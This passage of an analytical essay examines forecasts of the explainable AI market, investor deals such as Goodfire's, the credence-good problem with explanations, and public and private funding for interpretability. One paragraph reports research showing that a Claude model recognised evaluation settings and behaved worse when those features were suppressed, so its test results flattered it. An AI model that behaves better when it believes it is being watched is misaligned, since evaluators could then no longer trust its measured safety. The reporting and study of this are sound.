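The six publishers differ by about 10% on the size of the market in 2025 and by about 50% on its size in 2030. Most of the 2030 gap comes from the growth rate, since over five years a market grows 1.8 times as large at 13% a year and 2.6 times as large at 21%. Two other forecasts differ more on 2025. One, sold through GII Research, puts the market at $6.81 billion that year, while Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence's *Explainable AI Market projected to achieve a CAGR of 14.86%* (2025) puts it at $11.476 billion. By these forecasts, the market would reach about $16.0 billion and $22.9 billion, respectively, in 2030.

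### Why the agreement means little

Some of the publishers probably didn't measure the market separately, so their close agreement isn't good evidence of its size. Fortune Business Insights expects the market to grow from $11.1 billion in 2026 to $42.32 billion in 2034. Stratistics MRC's *AI Explainability (XAI) Tools Market Forecasts to 2034* (2026) gives almost the same forecast, with growth from $11.1 billion to $42.3 billion over the same period. Two separate studies of such a vaguely defined market are unlikely to produce matching figures for both years, so probably either one publisher copied the other or both used the same source.

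Roots Analysis' *Explainable AI Market* names the same 15 leading companies as Fortune Business Insights, in the same order. It values the market at $8.01 million in 2024 and $53.92 million in 2035. These are probably meant to be billions, because $8.01 billion growing at the stated 18.93% a year would fit with the other forecasts, but the page uses millions throughout. It also lists as a recent development a start-up that raised $8.5 million, more than its 2024 figure for the whole market.

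Market Glass also revised its figures without saying why. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) valued the market at $226.1 billion in 2024 and forecast $657.2 billion for 2030. A later edition gives $7.2 billion and $20.9 billion for the same years. The old figures are about 31 times the new ones, so a simple mix-up of units doesn't explain the change. Both editions give a growth rate of 19.5%, although software and other "solutions" grow faster than services in the older edition and more slowly in the newer one.

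In *Explainable AI* (2024), Mordor Intelligence forecast that the market would grow 19.69% a year, to $21.19 billion in 2029. According to Barchart's *Explainable AI Market Overview and Introduction*, the firm now expects growth of only 2.97% a year, from $6.52 billion in 2026 to $7.55 billion in 2031. That implies about $7.1 billion in 2029, a third of the earlier forecast. If the new figures are right, spending on explanation tools will barely grow while companies rapidly adopt AI, which would be strong evidence against the idea that deployment creates demand. But this forecast is no more credible than the others, and Mordor may have just narrowed its definition of the market.

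### What the forecasts count

Part of the trouble is that the market has no agreed definition. 360iResearch includes consulting, maintenance, system integration and whole AI platforms. Stratistics adds staff training and tools for governance and audit. BCC Research includes compliance support and model monitoring. Most of this money would pay for things other than computing why a model gave an output.

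Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for a platform for building and running its models, and the platform can also calculate SHAP values. A publisher could count the whole $1 million, or only the $20,000 that the bank might have paid for the SHAP feature alone. Counting the whole amount would make the bank's contribution to the market figure 50 times as large, and the publishers don't say in their public summaries which amount they count.

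The Business Research Company's definition is the strangest, because it includes factory equipment in the market, namely conveyor systems and high-speed pick-and-place machines. It also counts revenue from grants and donations, so a research grant could appear as a sale. Lucintel reports that the leading companies in explainable AI are expanding their manufacturing facilities. Both passages look like text left over from reports on other industries. They suggest that nobody checked the text closely, though they don't prove that the figures are wrong.

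The publishers disclose little about their methods. Lucintel says its analysts worked full time for four months and used interviews, financial statements and press releases. 360iResearch describes a literature review, a survey of product documents and interviews with practitioners. Neither says how many interviews it conducted or how it used them to reach a dollar total. Fortune Business Insights and BCC Research publish no method alongside their headline figures.

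One way to check the totals is to compare them with the market for the models themselves. Gartner (2026), another firm that sells research, expects spending on generative AI models to exceed $25 billion in 2026. Fortune Business Insights' $11.1 billion for explanation would be up to 44% of that. It's hard to believe that companies spend nearly half as much on explaining models as on generative models, even though many explanation tools are for other kinds of model, such as credit scorers. BCC Research uses a much broader definition of generative AI and values the market at $138.2 billion in 2026, which would bring the share down to about 8%. The comparison is of little use to a buyer or an investor because the result depends so much on the definition.

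### What investors have paid for

Actual transactions are better evidence. The best-known example is Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells tools for studying and changing a model's internal features. It announced a first funding round of $7 million in 2024, a second of $50 million in April 2025 and a third of $150 million in February 2026. The third round valued the company at $1.25 billion.

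Two of Goodfire's projects show demand for such tools from developers and scientists, who want to improve a model or learn something from it. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, to find biological concepts in the internal values of Evo 2, a model of DNA. For Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, it built detectors that use a language model's internal values to recognise personal information in messages. Neither project involved telling refused applicants why they were refused.

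The funding rounds show that investors expect demand, but they don't measure how much there is, and Goodfire didn't publish its revenue alongside them. Investors may also be betting that the knowledge used to explain models will help companies train better ones, which could make Goodfire valuable even if nobody paid for explanations.

Larger firms have bought several start-ups in this field. Apple acquired DarwinAI, a Canadian company, in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. The Business Research Company describes DarwinAI's product as a way to improve quality and efficiency in manufacturing, which may be why Apple, a manufacturer, wanted it. The same year, Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, bought the monitoring platform of TruEra, a start-up that had begun with explanation tools. The purchases show that the technology or the staff had some value. But start-up owners sell both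 when business is good and when they can't find enough customers, and without prices an outsider can't tell which happened. Stratistics still listed both companies among the key players in May 2026.

Revenue figures would show the size of the market, but few companies disclose them. The Business Research Company's list of major companies includes Microsoft, Nvidia and Equifax, none of which reports its sales of explanation tools separately. Most of the specialists are private companies that don't have to publish accounts. The forecasts are therefore estimates of a total whose largest parts are unknown.

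### Use that never appears as a sale

Even accurate sales figures would be a poor measure of how much people use explanation tools, because the most popular ones, such as LIME and SHAP, are free to download. In February 2026, according to Stratistics, Google released a major update to its free Learning Interpretability Tool, which can now draw attribution maps for models that combine pictures and text. 360iResearch says that such open-source projects set the standards that vendors and their customers adopt. A lender that uses SHAP to find the reasons for 100,000 refusals a year adds nothing to the market beyond what it spends on computing time and its own staff's wages.

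BCC Research expects software to dominate the market because companies are building explanation features into AI platforms and cloud services. This bundling can make market figures too low or too high. A publisher that counts only separate products will miss a bundled feature even if thousands of banks use it every day, while one that counts whole platforms will include banks that have never opened the explanation page. IT-Online reports an estimate that "solutions" made up 81.2% of revenue in 2024, but the figure doesn't show how many buyers looked at an explanation.

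Free tools also limit what a start-up can charge. It has to offer something that SHAP doesn't, such as support, documentation for auditors or a way to run the method on a very large model. This may be why so many companies in the field now sell monitoring or governance with explanation as one feature. Gartner also pairs explanation with the monitoring of language models in its advice. People could therefore be using explanation tools heavily even if few are sold separately, and a growing "explainable AI market" could consist mostly of monitoring.

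### A quality that buyers can't see

A more serious problem is that buyers may choose the wrong tools. A hospital comparing two products can see which one's saliency maps look more plausible, but not which one's maps more faithfully show what the classifier relied on. It won't necessarily find out by using them, either. After a year, the hospital may know how often the classifier was wrong about pneumonia but still not know whether the maps were faithful. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, because a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed all the new parts.

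Suppose two vendors sell tools that explain the same chest X-ray classifier, which relies on the side marker in a tenth of the films. The first vendor's maps are faithful, so in those films they highlight the corner where the marker is. The second vendor smooths its maps and favours the middle of the picture, so they nearly always highlight the lungs. At a demonstration, the second product looks better to the radiologists. The first vendor must also charge more to recover the money it spent on testing its maps. Unless the hospital can check which maps are faithful, the first vendor has good reason to stop testing its maps and smooth them too.

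A vendor could easily sell an existing explanation method to people it doesn't help. Guided Backprop makes clean, attractive maps, but it failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. Participants in *HIVE* said they would give up some accuracy to get an explanation, although they had just done badly with the explanations they were shown.

Published numbers don't solve the problem if buyers can't check them. Technavio claims that explanations built into hardware and basic software reach "up to 99% fidelity", but doesn't say what the 99% measures or who measured it. Deletion tests and their alternatives can rank the same methods differently, so a vendor can choose the test on which its product does best. Stratistics is more candid than most sellers, and lists the difficulty of explaining highly complex models faithfully with many existing techniques among the threats to the market.

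The argument doesn't apply to every buyer. A bank can check a counterfactual by running its model once with the smaller debt. A developer with access to the weights can change a feature and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Managers at the Siemens factory could count the defects workers found with and without heat maps, and if the maps help, their faithfulness may not matter much to the factory. The buyers most at risk are those who see only the pictures or attributions, such as hospitals that rent a classifier, and those who mainly need a document to show a regulator.

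Buyers of other credence goods rely on independent tests, certificates or liability for bad work. All of these need an agreed measure of quality, and researchers don't yet have one for faithfulness. A company that developed a good test would help every buyer and every honest competitor, but could charge few of them for it. This is the usual argument for funding research with public or charitable money.

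### Public and charitable money

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the largest public effort so far. Its explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid teams at universities and companies to develop explanation methods and test them on people. In a 2021 review of the programme, David Gunning and colleagues reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, most of them online and without supervision.

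People preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that didn't. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. The review also concluded that no single method of explanation suits all users. These findings fit later research fairly well. Haag's pooled average, for example, shows a very small gain from adding an explanation to a model's output.

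According to the review, explanations were more helpful when the model was wrong. This agrees with Müller's results for people looking for faults in a model. It doesn't agree with the *HIVE* experiments, in which Grad-CAM maps didn't help people find the right answer when the model was wrong. DARPA's teams were mostly testing methods they had developed themselves, so independent results deserve more weight.

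The programme left behind a collection of free software that vendors and researchers can use. Fortune Business Insights claims that the US government has invested about $1.8 billion in explainable AI research, and attributes the figure to the National Science Foundation without identifying a document. Until such a document is found, the figure is too poorly supported to use.

The White House returned to the subject in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan says that people still poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems, which makes the systems hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. It calls for DARPA to lead a programme with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The programme would cover interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and making them harder to fool. The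 plan also recommends making these subjects a priority in the government's next research strategy. It gives no budget, so it is evidence of official interest but not of spending.

Charitable funders have supported work that companies are less likely to sell. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American funder, invited proposals for about $40 million of research on AI safety. The topics included benchmarks for interpretability methods and more transparent designs for models. Interpretability was only part of the call, so less than $40 million was for explanation. If the credence-good argument is right, the market will neglect work such as benchmarks.

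### Whether companies will fund enough themselves

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for much more research in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He thought AI systems might become extremely powerful as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable for people to know so little about how they work. Anthropic aimed to be able to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He asked other companies to put more effort into the subject, urged academics to work on it, and wanted governments to require companies to publish their safety practices.

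Amodei also argued in the essay that companies will pay for this research without being asked. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need reasons for decisions. He gave the example of mortgage lending, where the law prevents lenders from using opaque models. If he is right, a company that can explain its model will win customers that its competitors can't serve, and the competitors will have to invest in interpretability too.

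Anthropic invested in Goodfire's second funding round, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also paid for research on what happens inside their models. A developer gains directly from finding a fault before its customers do. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, describes how researchers examined the model's internal features before release. Some of these features represented the idea that a situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed them, the model behaved worse in some of the tests, so its ordinary results had made it look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic had reason to want to know this even if no customer asked for an explanation.

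Other researchers doubt that more money will produce what Amodei hopes for. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability was unlikely to become a reliable way to detect deception by advanced models, and should be one safeguard among several. If he is right, companies have less reason to expect a large return from interpretability research, though he wasn't arguing for less of it.

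Private funding also goes to research on models that private companies own. Anthropic and its competitors have little reason to find out whether Grad-CAM is faithful for a hospital's pneumonia classifier, or whether SHAP gives a small lender accurate reasons. They can publish their methods, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it released software for drawing attribution graphs, but they decide which results to share and which models outsiders may examine.
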